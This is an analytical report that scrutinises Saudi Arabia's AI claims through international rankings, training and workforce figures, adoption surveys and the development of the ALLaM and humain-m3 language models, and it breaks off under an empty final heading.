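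Ranks also don't show the distances between countries. Coughlin's *The world's AI superpowers ranked* lists scores of 100 for the United States, 54 for China, 32 for Singapore, 30 for Britain and 26 for Canada. Canada is eighth, so Saudi Arabia, in 14th place, scored at most 26, about a quarter of the American score. Only six points separate third place from eighth. When scores are this close, a small change in a few indicators can move a country several places, and a rise of 17 places may reflect a fairly modest rise in the score.

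### Fifth in growth

In December 2025 Saudi newspapers reported a better result from the same index. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia ranks 5th globally, first in Arab world* (2025) put the Kingdom fifth globally for AI sector growth, and Okaz published the same report in Arabic. The claim seems to have come from an SDAIA post on X, which Ismail's *Saudi Arabia ranks 5th globally in AI sector growth* (2025) cites as the source.

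A country can be 14th overall and fifth in growth because the overall rank measures its current score and the growth rank measures how much that score has changed. If one country's score rises from 10 to 20 and another's from 40 to 44, the first has grown by 100% and the second by 10%, but the second is still far ahead. Countries that start low therefore have an advantage in growth rankings.

None of the three reports defines growth. It could mean the percentage change in the total score, the number of places gained, or an increase in a narrower measure such as investment. The climb from 31st to 14th would rank high by number of places gained, but it happened more than a year before the reports appeared.

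The Saudi Gazette credited the result partly to SDAIA's programmes, such as a service that helps start-ups verify customer data, a start-up accelerator and badges for ethical practice. SDAIA had approved more than 50 certificates for national AI companies. These programmes may be useful, but they probably didn't move an index with more than a hundred indicators very far. To show otherwise, SDAIA would have to identify the indicators they affected.

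### Whether there is a newer edition

SPA dates the 14th place to 2025, which is either a mistake or a reference to a newer edition in which Saudi Arabia kept its rank. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East repeated the date, probably from SPA. Ismail wrote in December 2025 that the growth rank came from the latest edition, which supports the idea that there was a newer one. But the Saudi Gazette did not mention the overall rank, and SDAIA would have had good reason to publicise it if Tortoise had just confirmed it.

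MCIT was still citing 14th place in the second half of 2026. If a newer edition had ranked Saudi Arabia higher, the ministry would surely have cited that instead. So 14th place is no evidence that the country rose after September 2024. At best, it means that Saudi Arabia kept pace with its competitors in 2025, which would be an achievement given how quickly they were investing.

Anyone who searches for a 2026 edition of Tortoise's index will find a different index with the same name. WITSA, an international alliance of technology industry associations, launched its own Global AI Index on 1 September (WITSA, 2026). It measures 105 economies with 83 indicators and tracks another 23. The two are even easier to confuse because WITSA's index has seven pillars and Tortoise's has seven sub-pillars, but their ranks can't be compared.

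### The IMD ranking of November 2026

IMD, a Swiss business school, ranks countries every year on digital competitiveness. For 2026 it rebuilt this ranking around AI and renamed it. IMD's *World Digital and AI Ranking 2026* (2026), published on 11 November, covers 70 economies in five areas: governance, technology and infrastructure, efficiency, workforce development, and values such as trust and ethics. IMD combines statistics with a survey of executives in each country, according to Netzwoche's *Schweiz verliert im KI-Ranking an Boden* (2026).

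Saudi coverage focused on the Kingdom's best results. SPA's report, carried by Arab News as *Saudi Arabia achieves leading positions in AI indicators* (2026), led with second place for awareness of AI-related cybersecurity risks and fourth place for both national AI strategy implementation and company adoption. Al-Eqtisadiah listed twelve individual criteria on which the Kingdom ranked between second and ninth, along with three broader categories. Neither report gave the overall rank.

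Saudi Arabia's overall rank was 11th at best, since it is not in the top ten listed in Inside IT's *Schweiz fällt zurück bei Digitalisierung* (2026). The United States, Singapore and the Netherlands lead that list. Switzerland is ninth, which makes it a useful comparison.

| Measure in the 2026 ranking | Saudi Arabia | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the national AI strategy | 4th | 45th |
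| Use of AI by cities | 7th | 48th |
| AI adoption (category) | 5th | 28th |
| AI investment and capital (category) | 11th | 31st |
| Overall | 11th or lower | 9th |

Saudi Arabia is at least 20 places ahead of Switzerland on each of the four AI measures but behind it overall, so it must have done considerably worse than Switzerland on much of the rest. That probably includes the areas where Switzerland is strong. Switzerland ranks first for its general regulatory framework, third for talent and fourth for its technological framework. Inside IT counts 88 criteria in the whole ranking, so the twelve in Al-Eqtisadiah's list are about 14% of them.

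Eight of those twelve are top-five places. The average economy has about six, since 88 criteria produce 440 top-five places for 70 economies. Saudi Arabia probably is strong by IMD's measures, because its eight are concentrated in AI and it may have others among the criteria the newspaper left out. But the list alone is weak evidence of that strength, since most countries could produce a fairly similar one by choosing their best results.

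### Which results are opinions

IMD's *A reputable ranking needs a solid methodology* confirms that the final scores draw on executives' perceptions. Saudi Arabia's second place for awareness of AI-related cyber risks almost certainly comes from the survey, because no official statistic covers awareness in 70 economies. The same goes for companies' protection of sensitive data, their treatment of biased algorithms and the public's trust in AI. The fourth places for strategy and company adoption probably reflect opinions too, though some countries do publish statistics on adoption. Private investment, where the Kingdom ranked ninth, is the most likely of the twelve to rest on financial records.

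Executives know things that statistics miss, including whether their companies use AI and whether the government's plans have reached them. But they rate their own countries by different standards. A Swiss executive may compare slow progress in public services with what Switzerland could afford, while a Saudi executive may compare 2026 with 2020. Companies that depend on state contracts also have some reason to rate the national strategy generously. The fourth place for strategy is therefore better evidence of Saudi executives' confidence than of how many of the strategy's projects SDAIA has completed. Direct surveys of AI use are a better guide to adoption.

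The sample size also limits how much a single criterion can show. For the 2025 edition, IMD analysed the answers of 6,000 senior executives to 21 questions, an average of about 87 executives for each of the 69 economies. If many countries have similar scores, a few different answers could separate fourth place from tenth.

Some of the November results may not have been new. In June, IMD's general competitiveness yearbook had already ranked Saudi Arabia fourth for society's access to AI, fifth for both company investment and trust, and seventh for AI skills, according to Sharikat Mubasher's *Saudi Arabia rises to 13th globally in IMD competitiveness rankings*. Its November ranks on these subjects were the same. IMD probably used one set of survey answers for both publications, in which case the two sets of ranks should count as a single result.

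### A less flattering rank

Saudi Arabia placed 22nd of 69 economies in IMD's 2025 digital ranking, which the school has since rebuilt, up five places in a year. MEA Tech Watch's *Saudi Arabia Rises Five Places to 22nd* puts it 19th for readiness for the future, 23rd for technology and 26th for knowledge, its weakest area, which covers talent, education and science. This is consistent with the Global AI Index, where the country ranks first for strategy but lower overall, since educating a generation of scientists takes a government much longer than writing a strategy.

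Saudi Arabia's regional position also depends on the index. Saudi reports present the country as first in the Arab world on the Global AI Index. In IMD's 2025 ranking, it was third in the Gulf, behind the United Arab Emirates in ninth place and Qatar in 20th, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia up 5 places in IMD digital competitiveness ranking*. The two results are compatible because IMD measured digital competitiveness in general.

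Arturo Bris, who directs the IMD centre responsible for the ranking, said that economies sheltered from trade disputes were "leapfrogging ahead" that year while others suffered. A country can therefore rise partly because its competitors did badly. Bris gave Qatar as an example, but Saudi Arabia may also have risen five places partly for this reason.

Comparing the 2025 and 2026 ranks directly would be misleading because IMD changed its method. According to Inside IT, IMD attributed Switzerland's fall from first to ninth mainly to the new criteria on AI. Netzwoche puts Switzerland third in 2025, perhaps because IMD recalculated the older ranks with the new method. If so, the change of method alone lowered Switzerland by two places. It could also have moved Saudi Arabia, probably upwards, given the country's strong results on AI.

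### The GovTech Maturity Index

The World Bank's GovTech Maturity Index measures how far governments have moved their work onto digital systems. It covers central government systems, online services, citizen participation, and the laws and institutions that support them. The index is about digital government more than AI, so a country could score well with little AI expertise. It is more relevant to the announcement's claim about the National Data Lake, but it mostly records whether systems exist, so a high score would not show how well the lake's 430 systems work together.

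Other rankings use the World Bank's index as an input. *Data Critique*, part of a University of California project on AI development, describes a government AI readiness index that measures digital capacity using the World Bank's index and the United Nations' survey of online government. A country that does well on the World Bank's index therefore gets credit for it again in the readiness index, so good ranks from two publishers can rest partly on the same data.

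The readiness index gives every indicator, dimension and pillar equal weight, which can make some indicators count for much more than others. If one dimension has two indicators and another has ten, each indicator in the first counts five times as much as each in the second. Equal weights avoid arguments about which subject matters most, but they make an indicator's influence depend on how the index groups its indicators.

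Middle East AI News reports that Saudi Arabia ranked first in the Middle East and Africa in the 2025 edition of the consultancy Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index. That edition has a new six-pillar structure, so comparing it with earlier editions carries the same risk as comparing IMD's rankings.

### The case for and against rankings

Rankings have an advantage over most of the evidence in the announcement because someone outside the Saudi government calculated them, using one method for every country. SPA can call a project the largest of its kind without naming the others, but Tortoise has to rank the Kingdom against 82 other countries. IMD argues that its results help governments and companies decide where to invest, whom to work with and which skills to develop. This is reasonable if they study the component rankings. A minister would learn little about what to fix from the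 country's overall rank of 22nd, but could start with its rank of 26th for knowledge.

The most common criticism of the rankings is that they rarely agree. Singapore, Estonia or China can appear as a world leader in AI readiness, depending on the index. Publishers can fairly answer that the indices measure different things, since a country may be excellent at digital government and have no large AI companies. But this also means that no single rank can settle whether a country is "good at AI", although governments tend to use ranks that way. Stanford's use of public data and adjustable weights addresses the complaint about arbitrary weights better than expert consultation alone, but it cannot help where countries publish no data.

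High stakes can also corrupt a ranking. In 2021 the World Bank ended its Doing Business ranking after investigators found that staff had improperly altered data for several countries, including Saudi Arabia. There is no sign of anything similar at Tortoise or IMD. The more ordinary risk is that governments concentrate on whatever earns points. Publishing a strategy takes little effort, so governments will publish more of them if an index rewards it.

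Selective reporting is the bigger problem in the Saudi case. Arab News' *Report ranks Saudi Arabia No. 1 in the world for security* (April 2026) also credited the Kingdom with first place for the empowerment of women in AI, based on Stanford's annual AI Index. This probably refers to the share of women among AI researchers and developers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts that share at 32.3% in Saudi Arabia, 30.1% in Australia and 29.6% in Canada, and adds that no country comes close to parity. The Saudi figure is good by international standards, but "empowerment" suggests something about pay, seniority and influence, which a headcount does not measure.

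The comparison group can also change from one claim to the next. In one passage, MCIT compares the Kingdom with the whole world on telecommunications, with the G20 group of large economies on regulation and digital competitiveness, and with both the Arab world and the whole world on AI. Each rank may be correct, but a ministry that can choose the index, the indicator and the group will nearly always find a high one. SDAIA could avoid this problem, and make the national strategy's target of a top-15 place a real test, by choosing one index in advance and publishing the Kingdom's overall rank and all its component ranks every year.

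## Training counts, workforce data and surveys of use

More than a million Saudis had joined SAMAI, the free introduction to AI, by November 2025, four months before the Cabinet named 2026 the Year of AI. Officials have said both that a million people registered and that a million completed the training, so it is unclear how many finished. The 11,000 trained specialists in the announcement are a separate group, and SDAIA does not appear to have said how many of them work in AI. In 2025, 45% of internet users and 33% of businesses reported using AI, up from 22% and 28% a year earlier.

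### What a SAMAI participant does

SAMAI is an online course in Arabic, open to Saudi citizens of any age. Okaz reports that participants who finish the training hours receive a certificate from SDAIA. According to Arab News' *More than 1 million Saudis trained in AI via SAMAI initiative* (2025), the course uses simple language and visual explanations to cover the origins of AI, its uses in daily life, its effects on work and its possible future. Ahmed Al-Ghamdi, who runs SDAIA's training division, said in an interview at the UNESCO forum in September that ethics, responsible use and looking after data were an important part of the training (Joudah, *Saudi Arabia trains over 1m people in push for ethical AI*, 2026).

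SDAIA does not appear to publish how many hours SAMAI takes or whether participants must pass a test. Mostaqbali, an MCIT programme for 50,000 people on the same e-learning platform, FutureX, has 23 tracks that total more than 300 hours, according to SceneNow's *Saudi Arabia Launches ‘Mostaqbali’ to Train 50,000 in AI*. SAMAI is almost certainly much shorter, since a million people, most of them with jobs, are unlikely to have found 300 hours for it.

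Far fewer people took MCIT's more demanding courses in 2025. According to MCIT's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), more than 400,000 people took its digital awareness courses, about 21,000 took its Future Skills programmes, 800 took intensive technical training and 100 trained on the job at international companies. SAMAI seems closest to the awareness courses. That is reasonable for a programme offered to the whole population, and raising public awareness is one of its stated aims, but SAMAI does not prepare people to build AI systems.

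### Enrolled, trained or certified

Most people who sign up for free online courses usually don't finish them, so enrolment can be many times higher than completion. Reports on SAMAI often treat the two figures as the same. In July 2025, Saudi Gazette's *Over 424,000 Saudis enroll in AI training as SDAIA scales national transformation* gave 424,000 as the number of people enrolled, while Middle East AI News' *SAMAI AI training reaches 424,000 Saudi citizens* gave it as the number trained.

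The official statement on the first million has the same problem. The Ministry of Education's *A National Celebration* says that the programme trained and certified more than one million citizens, and later that more than one million registered. Both could be true only if nearly everyone who registered finished, or if registrations were well above one million. Arab News gives 1.2 million participants. If one million of them finished, the completion rate was above 80%, which would be extraordinary for a free online course.

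Arab News also writes that 9% "of these" are working-age Saudis who earned certificates. Taken literally, that means only about 90,000 certificates. Arab News more likely garbled a remark by SDAIA's spokesman, Majed Al-Shehri. CDO Magazine's *Saudi Arabia Trains One Million Citizens in AI Skills Under SAMAI Initiative* (2025) reports him as saying that one million people is about 9% of the working-age population. But a completion rate near 9% would be fairly normal for this kind of course, so the literal reading could be correct. SDAIA could resolve this by publishing the number of certificates, which its platform presumably records.

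The 2022 census counted about 18.8 million Saudi citizens. One million participants is 5.3% of them, and 1.2 million is 6.4%. Al-Shehri's 9% implies a working-age population of about 11 million, which is plausible for a country with many children. If some participants were school pupils, the 9% figure slightly overstates the reach among adults.

According to the Ministry of Education, 70% of participants were employed and 30% were students. These shares add up to 100%, which leaves out anyone unemployed, retired or at home, although Arab News says the course appealed to job seekers. Women made up 52% of participants, and unemployment among Saudi women was 10.3% in 2025, according to Jadwa's *Saudi labor market update 2025* (2026). "Employed" may therefore have meant everyone who was not a student, in which case SAMAI trained fewer than 700,000 workers.

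The official statements include no test scores or follow-up of participants. A Saudi contact point submitted the programme's entry in the OECD's policy register, *One Million Saudi in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which lists aims and partners but no results. SDAIA could send the same ten questions to a random sample of certificate holders and to people who registered but never started. The comparison would be imperfect, because people who finish a course tend to be more interested in the subject, but it would be more informative than a count of participants.

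SAMAI's second phase, which SDAIA launched with 11 ministries in early 2026, may be easier to evaluate. It teaches government employees to use AI in their work, so a ministry could check whether trained staff handle cases faster or make fewer mistakes.

### The 11,000 specialists

By the end of 2024, SDAIA had trained 9,775 specialists and 260 scientists and experts, according to Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia urges citizens to register for SAMAI training initiative* (2025), which cites the annual report on Vision 2030. The March 2026 announcement's figure of "more than 11,000" is plausible given those totals. A later SPA report, Al Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Leads Development Drive to Empower National Capabilities in Data and AI* (2026), gives 14,495 "specialists and experts".

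The second increase looks too fast to come from training alone. SDAIA's count rose by about 1,000 people in the fourteen months before the announcement, and then by about 3,500 within the same year. The March figure may have been out of date when SPA published it, or SDAIA may have widened the category. The 14,495 would be 72% of the national strategy's target of 20,000, if "specialist" means the same thing in both. SDAIA could mean a person with a master's degree in machine learning or someone who took a course of a few weeks.

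People trained as specialists also do not necessarily work in the field. According to MCIT's annual report, more than 17,000 people were employed in data and AI in 2025. That is more than SDAIA had trained, so thousands of them must have learned their skills elsewhere. It is unclear how many of SDAIA's trainees are among the 17,000. A survey of graduates a year after their course would answer this, and universities in many countries routinely run such surveys.

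SDAIA's training total is now 1,563,983 people, less than 1% of whom are specialists and experts. The total was 779,000 at the end of 2024, including 590,000 young people it taught through academic partnerships. Adding SAMAI's first million to the 779,000 would give almost 1.8 million, more than the current total. Either the 2024 figure already included some SAMAI participants, or SDAIA counted each person once even if they took several courses. Counting each person once would be good practice and would make the new total more reliable than one made by adding up the figures for each course.

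### AI in schools and universities

The National Center for Curricula, with the Ministry of Education, MCIT and SDAIA, introduced AI as a subject at every stage of general education in the 2025–26 school year, Okaz reports. More than six million pupils now study it, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Prepares for the AI Age by Building National Talent*. The school curriculum therefore reaches about five times as many people as SAMAI, and pupils can't drop out of it as SAMAI's learners can. The announcement does not mention the curriculum, though it may prove more important than SAMAI.

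The official accounts give much more detail on the number of pupils than on the lessons. Pupils would learn something quite different from training a simple image classifier in a weekly lesson than from reading an occasional chapter on what AI is. The timetable and textbooks for each age group would show which is closer to what schools do.

There is little evidence on whether teachers are ready. MCIT counts more than 13,000 people who benefited from programmes to train teachers in AI, or about one for every 460 pupils. With classes of 30, each trained teacher would have to cover about 15 classes. A teacher could just about manage this if each class had one AI lesson a week, but trained teachers won't be spread evenly across the country, so many pupils probably learn about AI from someone without this training. The count also doesn't show how long the training lasted. Lesson observations or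 a test of teachers' knowledge would be more informative.

More than 30 universities have made an AI course compulsory for all students, and 79% of Saudi universities include AI courses in their programmes, Asharq Al-Awsat reports. MCIT lists the compulsory courses among its results for 2025, so they predate the agreements SDAIA signed with 14 universities in February 2026. Those agreements cover undergraduates in every discipline, but Middle East AI News describes them as memoranda of understanding, which are normally not binding. The number of students who took the course would therefore be better evidence of training than the number of agreements. MCIT also reports training 1,500 faculty members in programmes involving 40 universities.

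Majed Al-Qathami, a professor of information systems at Umm Al-Qura University, told Asharq Al-Awsat that economic value comes when students can develop technology for local problems. By that standard, the number of graduates who can build and test an AI system matters more than compulsory introductory teaching. That teaching should still have a longer effect than the seminars SDAIA held at universities in November 2026. But the first pupils to study AI at school only began leaving in summer 2026, so neither the teaching nor the seminars can explain the workforce figures for 2025.

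### Who counts as a technology worker

MCIT reported in August 2026 that the technology workforce had grown from 150,000 in 2018 to about 426,000. Its annual report gives 380,000 for 2024 and 411,000 for 2025. On 30 August, less than three weeks after MCIT published the 426,000 figure, Alswaha put the number of technology jobs at 410,000, according to Ajel News' *Saudi Arabia tops global digital readiness, tech sector jobs surge* (2026). The minister was probably using the end-of-2025 figure. By either count, the workforce is more than two and a half times its 2018 size.

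The workforce figures are fairly close, but their labels differ. MCIT's annual report refers to jobs in the information and communications technology (ICT) sector. A ministry official quoted by the Saudi Gazette in September 2025 spoke of 389,000 "specialists in digital professions", and MCIT's website lists 410,000 people in "digital economy professions". A count of jobs in the ICT sector would include an accountant at a telephone company but not a programmer at a bank, and a count of digital professions would do the reverse.

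MCIT's count of 426,000 technology workers appears to include many people outside the information and communication sector. Companies in that sector employed 1.3% of all workers in the first quarter of 2026, according to the government data site DataSaudi. If 426,000 people were 1.3% of the workforce, the Kingdom would have about 33 million workers, roughly as many as its whole population at the 2022 census, including children. So most of the 426,000 must work in other industries, in jobs that MCIT considers technological. That is a legitimate way to count, but the total depends on which job titles MCIT includes. If MCIT added titles after 2018, some of the growth would be reclassification.

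MCIT puts women's share of the technology workforce at 35%, up from 7% in 2018 according to the Saudi Gazette. DataSaudi reports that the information and communication industry employs 0.8% of working women and 1.4% of working men. Women could hold 35% of the jobs in that industry only if they were almost half of all workers in the Kingdom, but the industry's 1.3% share of all workers implies that they are about a sixth. MCIT may be counting women in digital professions across the economy, or only Saudi nationals. The share has probably risen, since Saudi women entered many occupations in these years, but 35% is not the share of technology company jobs held by women.

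The 17,000 people working in data and AI are about 4% of the 426,000 ICT workers that the Ministry of Communications and Information Technology reported for 2025. The ministry calls the whole workforce a "national talent base", but it puts the Saudi share at 65.57%, which means foreigners hold about a third of the jobs.

Government hiring policy also contributed to the growth. The Human Resources Development Fund, a state fund that supports the employment of Saudis, helped 65,000 of them into ICT jobs between 2020 and mid-2025, according to its *65,000 Saudi nationals hired in the ICT Sector* (2025). Some of them might have found such jobs anyway. Technology is a growing employer, but it was not the main source of new jobs for Saudis in 2025. Jadwa, an investment firm, found that the largest gains in Saudi employment that year were in administrative services, education and health, and attributes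 them mostly to rules that reserve jobs in 269 professions for Saudis.

### AI professionals who move to the Kingdom

According to MCIT, the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* places Saudi Arabia among the economies with the highest net inflow of AI professionals in 2025, alongside Luxembourg, Australia and Switzerland. The World Bank uses LinkedIn data and measures net inflow as arrivals minus departures per 10,000 LinkedIn members in the country.

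LinkedIn's records have an advantage over surveys because they cover many countries in the same way and don't come from the Saudi government. But members write their own profiles, and "AI professional" can mean little more than that someone listed certain skills. The records also miss people who don't use the site and moves by members who don't update their location. Foreign specialists at international companies are probably more likely to keep their profiles current than Saudis in secure government jobs, so arrivals may be easier to see than departures. Rates per member also favour countries where few people use LinkedIn.

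A high inflow fits the Kingdom's spending on HUMAIN and data centres, which created jobs that local graduates could not yet fill. It is evidence that Saudi employers can attract AI workers, but not that Saudi training is producing them. The data also predate the Iranian attacks of March 2026, which may have made specialists who moved to Riyadh in 2025 for high salaries reconsider. The 2026 figures will therefore be a much harder test of whether Saudi employers can attract AI workers.

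MCIT also reports a net inflow of 3.08 among "leading AI authors and innovators", but does not say what the number is a share or rate of, so it is hard to interpret.

### How many people and businesses use AI

The best-known survey result, from the technology regulator CST, is that 45.2% of internet users in Saudi Arabia used AI tools in 2025, up from 21.5% in 2024 (Arab News, *Saudi AI tool adoption more than doubles to 45.2%*, August 2026). A separate official survey found that 99% of people aged 15 to 74 used the internet in 2025, according to the Saudi Gazette, so 45.2% is close to the share of everyone in that age range who used AI tools.

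Use of AI tools is highest among people in their twenties, at 55.7%, and falls to 14.8% among those aged 60 to 74. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia’s Use of AI Tools Surges to 45.2%* reports that 52.8% of women use them, compared with 39.4% of men. One possible reason for this gap is that the Kingdom has millions of foreign workers, most of them men and many in manual jobs with little need for AI tools. Testing this explanation would require separate results for Saudis and foreigners.

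SAMAI can explain at most about a fifth of the increase. The Kingdom has more than 32 million residents, perhaps 26 million of them in the survey's age range, so a rise of 24 percentage points means about six million new users. SAMAI would account for only 1.2 million of them even if every participant started using AI because of the course. Better and more widely available products probably explain most of the increase.

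A separate business survey by the General Authority for Statistics (GASTAT) found that 33.1% of establishments used AI in 2025, up from 27.6% in 2024. Arab News' *Saudi AI adoption among businesses rises to 33% in 2025* (2026) calls this a 20% rise, which is the relative increase; the share rose by 5.5 percentage points. The share was highest among information and communication businesses, at 61.1%. Okaz describes the measure as the share of establishments that use AI in their activities. A shop that writes its advertisements with a chatbot could therefore count as much as an oil company that runs AI across its refineries, so the figure does not measure how much each establishment uses AI.

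| Group | Period | Compiler | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet users | 2024 | CST | 21.5% used AI tools |
| Internet users | 2025 | CST | 45.2% used AI tools |
| Establishments | 2024 | GASTAT | 27.6% used AI |
| Establishments | 2025 | GASTAT | 33.1% used AI |
| Government workers | Published February 2026 | Public First | About two thirds used AI daily |

The last row comes from Public First, a British research consultancy that ranked Saudi Arabia first in the world for AI adoption in the public sector. Middle East AI News reported the result. Public First found that two thirds of government workers use AI every day, which is hard to reconcile with CST's survey, where a smaller share of every age group used AI at all. Government offices may have adopted AI unusually quickly, and use may have grown between the two surveys. But a survey of public employees can easily reach too many office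 workers and too few nurses, teachers and soldiers, and people who are keen on AI may be more willing to respond. The result is therefore better evidence about office-based Saudi civil servants than about the public sector as a whole.

Executives' opinions also suggest wider use of AI than GASTAT's figures do. The Kingdom's fourth place for company adoption in the IMD ranking is probably based on those opinions, but two thirds of establishments reported no use of AI in 2025. Executives in a survey like IMD's tend to work at larger companies, which usually adopt new technology first.

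Records of what people do would be a useful check on all these answers. CST's report includes one, a list of the most-downloaded AI apps. ChatGPT came first, followed by Google's Gemini and the Chinese app DeepSeek, with HUMAIN's app further down. Saudis therefore seem to use mostly foreign AI products. But downloads do not show how often people use an app. The companies that run these apps could measure that from their logs, though each could do so only for its own users.

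### Adoption in banks

Financial companies are among the heaviest users of AI in GASTAT's survey. In 2025, 52.9% of finance and insurance establishments used it. Arab News' *Saudi businesses step up AI use as adoption reaches 27.6%* (2025) reports a figure of 44.7% for 2024.

*Saudi banks accelerate AI adoption as cyber risks mount* (Narayanan, 2026) reported in late November on a more recent survey, in which 67% of Saudi financial institutions expected to deploy AI at full scale within twelve months. This figure is higher than the earlier one, but it is a forecast, and companies are often optimistic about their own technology projects. Significant use was still mainly in support functions. "Full-scale" could mean a writing assistant for every employee or a system that decides who gets a loan, and the second would need far more testing and supervision.

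GASTAT's figure and the 67% can both be right. A bank that has used AI for years to sort documents would count as a user in 2025 and could still expect full deployment a year later. GASTAT's category probably also includes small insurance brokers and exchange offices, which need AI less than a large bank does. The simplest way to test the forecast is to ask the same institutions again in November 2027.

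### Whether anything changed after March 2026

The surveys do not yet show whether the Year of AI made a difference. CST's and GASTAT's figures on AI end in 2025, Public First published its results in February 2026, and the reports include no earlier edition of the bank survey for comparison. GASTAT has released one household survey from 2026, *99.6% of individuals aged 15-74 use the internet in the Kingdom* (2026), but its headline result is about internet use, which was already almost universal.

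MCIT's workforce count rose by 15,000 between the end of 2025 and August 2026, a slightly slower rate than in 2025, when it rose by 31,000. If Alswaha's 410,000 was a current figure, the workforce did not grow.

The surveys for 2026 will probably come out in 2027. If use rose by as many percentage points in 2026 as it did in 2025, about 69% of internet users and 39% of establishments would report using AI. Only results clearly above those levels would suggest that adoption sped up during the Year of AI, and new products could also have caused the faster growth.

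## Tests of Saudi-built language models

The claim that Saudi Arabia is a leader in AI model development in the Arab world probably rests on a Stanford count of models, which does not measure their quality. Test scores give the claim less support. A small version of ALLaM, the model family that SDAIA began, scored well below a similar-sized model from the UAE in a 2026 test of Arab culture. In September 2026 HUMAIN reported that its new model, humain-m3, had beaten leading American models in Arabic, but the Chinese company MiniMax developed the model for HUMAIN.

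### The measure behind the claim

The announcement, as Al Riyadh Daily printed it, claims first place in the Arab world for developing advanced models in the same sentence as 14th place in the Global AI Index, so readers could assume that both results come from Tortoise. GulfTech News attributes the first-place ranking to Stanford University. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia ranks third globally in advanced AI model development* (2025) had earlier reported that the Kingdom ranked third worldwide, behind the United States and China, in Stanford's 2025 AI Index. That would also put it first among Arab countries, so these are probably the same result.

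Neither report explains how Stanford measured development. Stanford probably counted models, because the AI Index lists notable models by the country of the organisation that made them. The numbers fall steeply after the two leaders, so a country may need only a few models to come third. In such a count, a small model adapted from an American one also adds as much to the total as a large model trained from scratch.

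A 2025 edition mostly covers 2024, the year SDAIA published its technical paper on ALLaM. Developers in the UAE and Qatar have released several Arabic models since then, so a first-place ranking from that edition was already old when SPA used it in March 2026.

### How SDAIA adapted a model to Arabic

In *ALLaM*, Bari, Alnumay and colleagues (2024) describe four Arabic language models they built at SDAIA. They made three by taking Llama 2, which the American company Meta had released for others to build on, and continuing its training with Arabic text. These had 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They trained the fourth, with 7 billion parameters, from scratch.

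The first problem with Llama 2 was its vocabulary. Language models process text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Llama 2's vocabulary suits English and splits many Arabic words into single letters or even smaller units. Arabic text therefore takes more tokens, which slows training and answering and reduces how much text the model can handle at once. SDAIA built a separate Arabic vocabulary and added the missing tokens to Llama 2's.

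Each new token also needs a starting value, a list of numbers that represents it inside the model. SDAIA used the average of the values of the old tokens that made up the new one. For example, if Llama 2 split *kitab* ("book") into its four Arabic letters, the new token for the whole word would start as the average of those letters' values. Training went much faster this way than with random starting values.

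SDAIA then trained the two smaller models on 1.2 trillion tokens, 45% of them Arabic and 55% English, and the largest on half as many. It kept so much English because a model trained on a new language can lose ability in the old one. SDAIA trained the model built from scratch on 4 trillion English tokens and then the same mixture, more than four times as many tokens as it used for the extended model of the same size. The model built from scratch did better, but it had processed 2 trillion more tokens even counting Meta's original training of Llama 2, so the comparison does not show that starting from scratch is better in itself.

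Because Arabic text was scarce, SDAIA supplemented 270 billion tokens of original Arabic with another 270 billion machine-translated from English books, web pages, scientific papers and Wikipedia articles. The translations helped connect the model's abilities in the two languages, but translated Wikipedia articles still cover the subjects that English-speaking editors chose. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi avoided translations for its Falcon-Arabic model. It added 32,000 Arabic tokens to an existing model's vocabulary and trained the model on native Arabic text, according to *New Arabic language model outperforms larger competitors*.

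*Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) describes ALLaM's data as the largest Arabic-language dataset in the world, with more than 3 trillion tokens compiled with the help of over 400 experts and 160 government organisations. Most of the tokens were not Arabic. The total appears to include the 2 trillion tokens on which Meta had trained Llama 2, and only about 8% of it was original Arabic.

Dialect text is even scarcer. Arabs learn Modern Standard Arabic at school and use it in books, news and official documents, but at home they speak regional dialects with different vocabulary and grammar. Web pages, news and books made up about 98% of ALLaM's original Arabic. SDAIA also dropped web documents if its software identified their language with less than 95% confidence, which may have removed some dialect and some text that mixes Arabic with English. *Large Language Models and Arabic Content*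 (2025) lists dialect variation among ALLaM's continuing difficulties.

In the last stage, SDAIA trained the models to follow instructions and to favour acceptable answers over unacceptable ones. People checked about 26,000 training examples for this stage, on subjects including religion, Middle Eastern culture and ethical dilemmas. A developer can build in local norms most directly at this stage, which takes far less data than teaching a model the language.

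SDAIA's own tests from 2024 are now only of historical interest. The largest ALLaM scored 75.9% on questions from Arab school exams, against 62.4% for the UAE's Jais, a model less than half its size. But Jais scored 88.4% on a test of common-sense sentence completion, against ALLaM's 57.9%. In a separate comparison, human judges ranked the 13-billion-parameter ALLaM behind GPT-4 and about level with a much larger Canadian model.

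### From ALLaM to humain-m3

HUMAIN later adopted ALLaM, and in August 2025 it launched HUMAIN Chat, an Arabic chatbot that runs on a 34-billion-parameter version. HUMAIN (2025) called this version the world's most advanced "Arabic-first" model, a category that excludes ChatGPT and the other general products that have more downloads than HUMAIN's app.

HUMAIN has since added a line of computers called Horizon and a product called HUMAIN One, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026). The French developer Mistral also announced a collaboration with HUMAIN worth hundreds of millions of euros, which includes plans for frontier models that perform strongly in Arabic.

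The most important foreign model so far is humain-m3, which HUMAIN (2026) announced at LEAP on 3 September. According to the press release, which GDN Online reproduces, HUMAIN commissioned the model and MiniMax delivered it. It has 428 billion parameters and extends MiniMax's M3 model with more than a trillion tokens of native Arabic. That is nearly four times as much original Arabic as SDAIA had for ALLaM, although the two models may divide text into tokens differently.

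HUMAIN first offered humain-m3 as a research preview on HUMAIN Node, its developer platform. It planned to complete safety training and then, in October, publish the weights, the parameters others need to run the model on their own machines. The preview's scores are for an unfinished model. Safety training can change how a model answers, so the final version needs testing again.

Alhamawi (2026), in *HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027*, reports HUMAIN's promise that the world's largest open-weight model, with 3 trillion parameters, would become available in Saudi Arabia in December. This may just mean that HUMAIN would host someone else's model. The article also says that HUMAIN will own its entire stack, "engineered, operated and built in the Kingdom", but that description cannot include the American chips HUMAIN uses, and it would not fit humain-m3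 either.

### What the comparisons found

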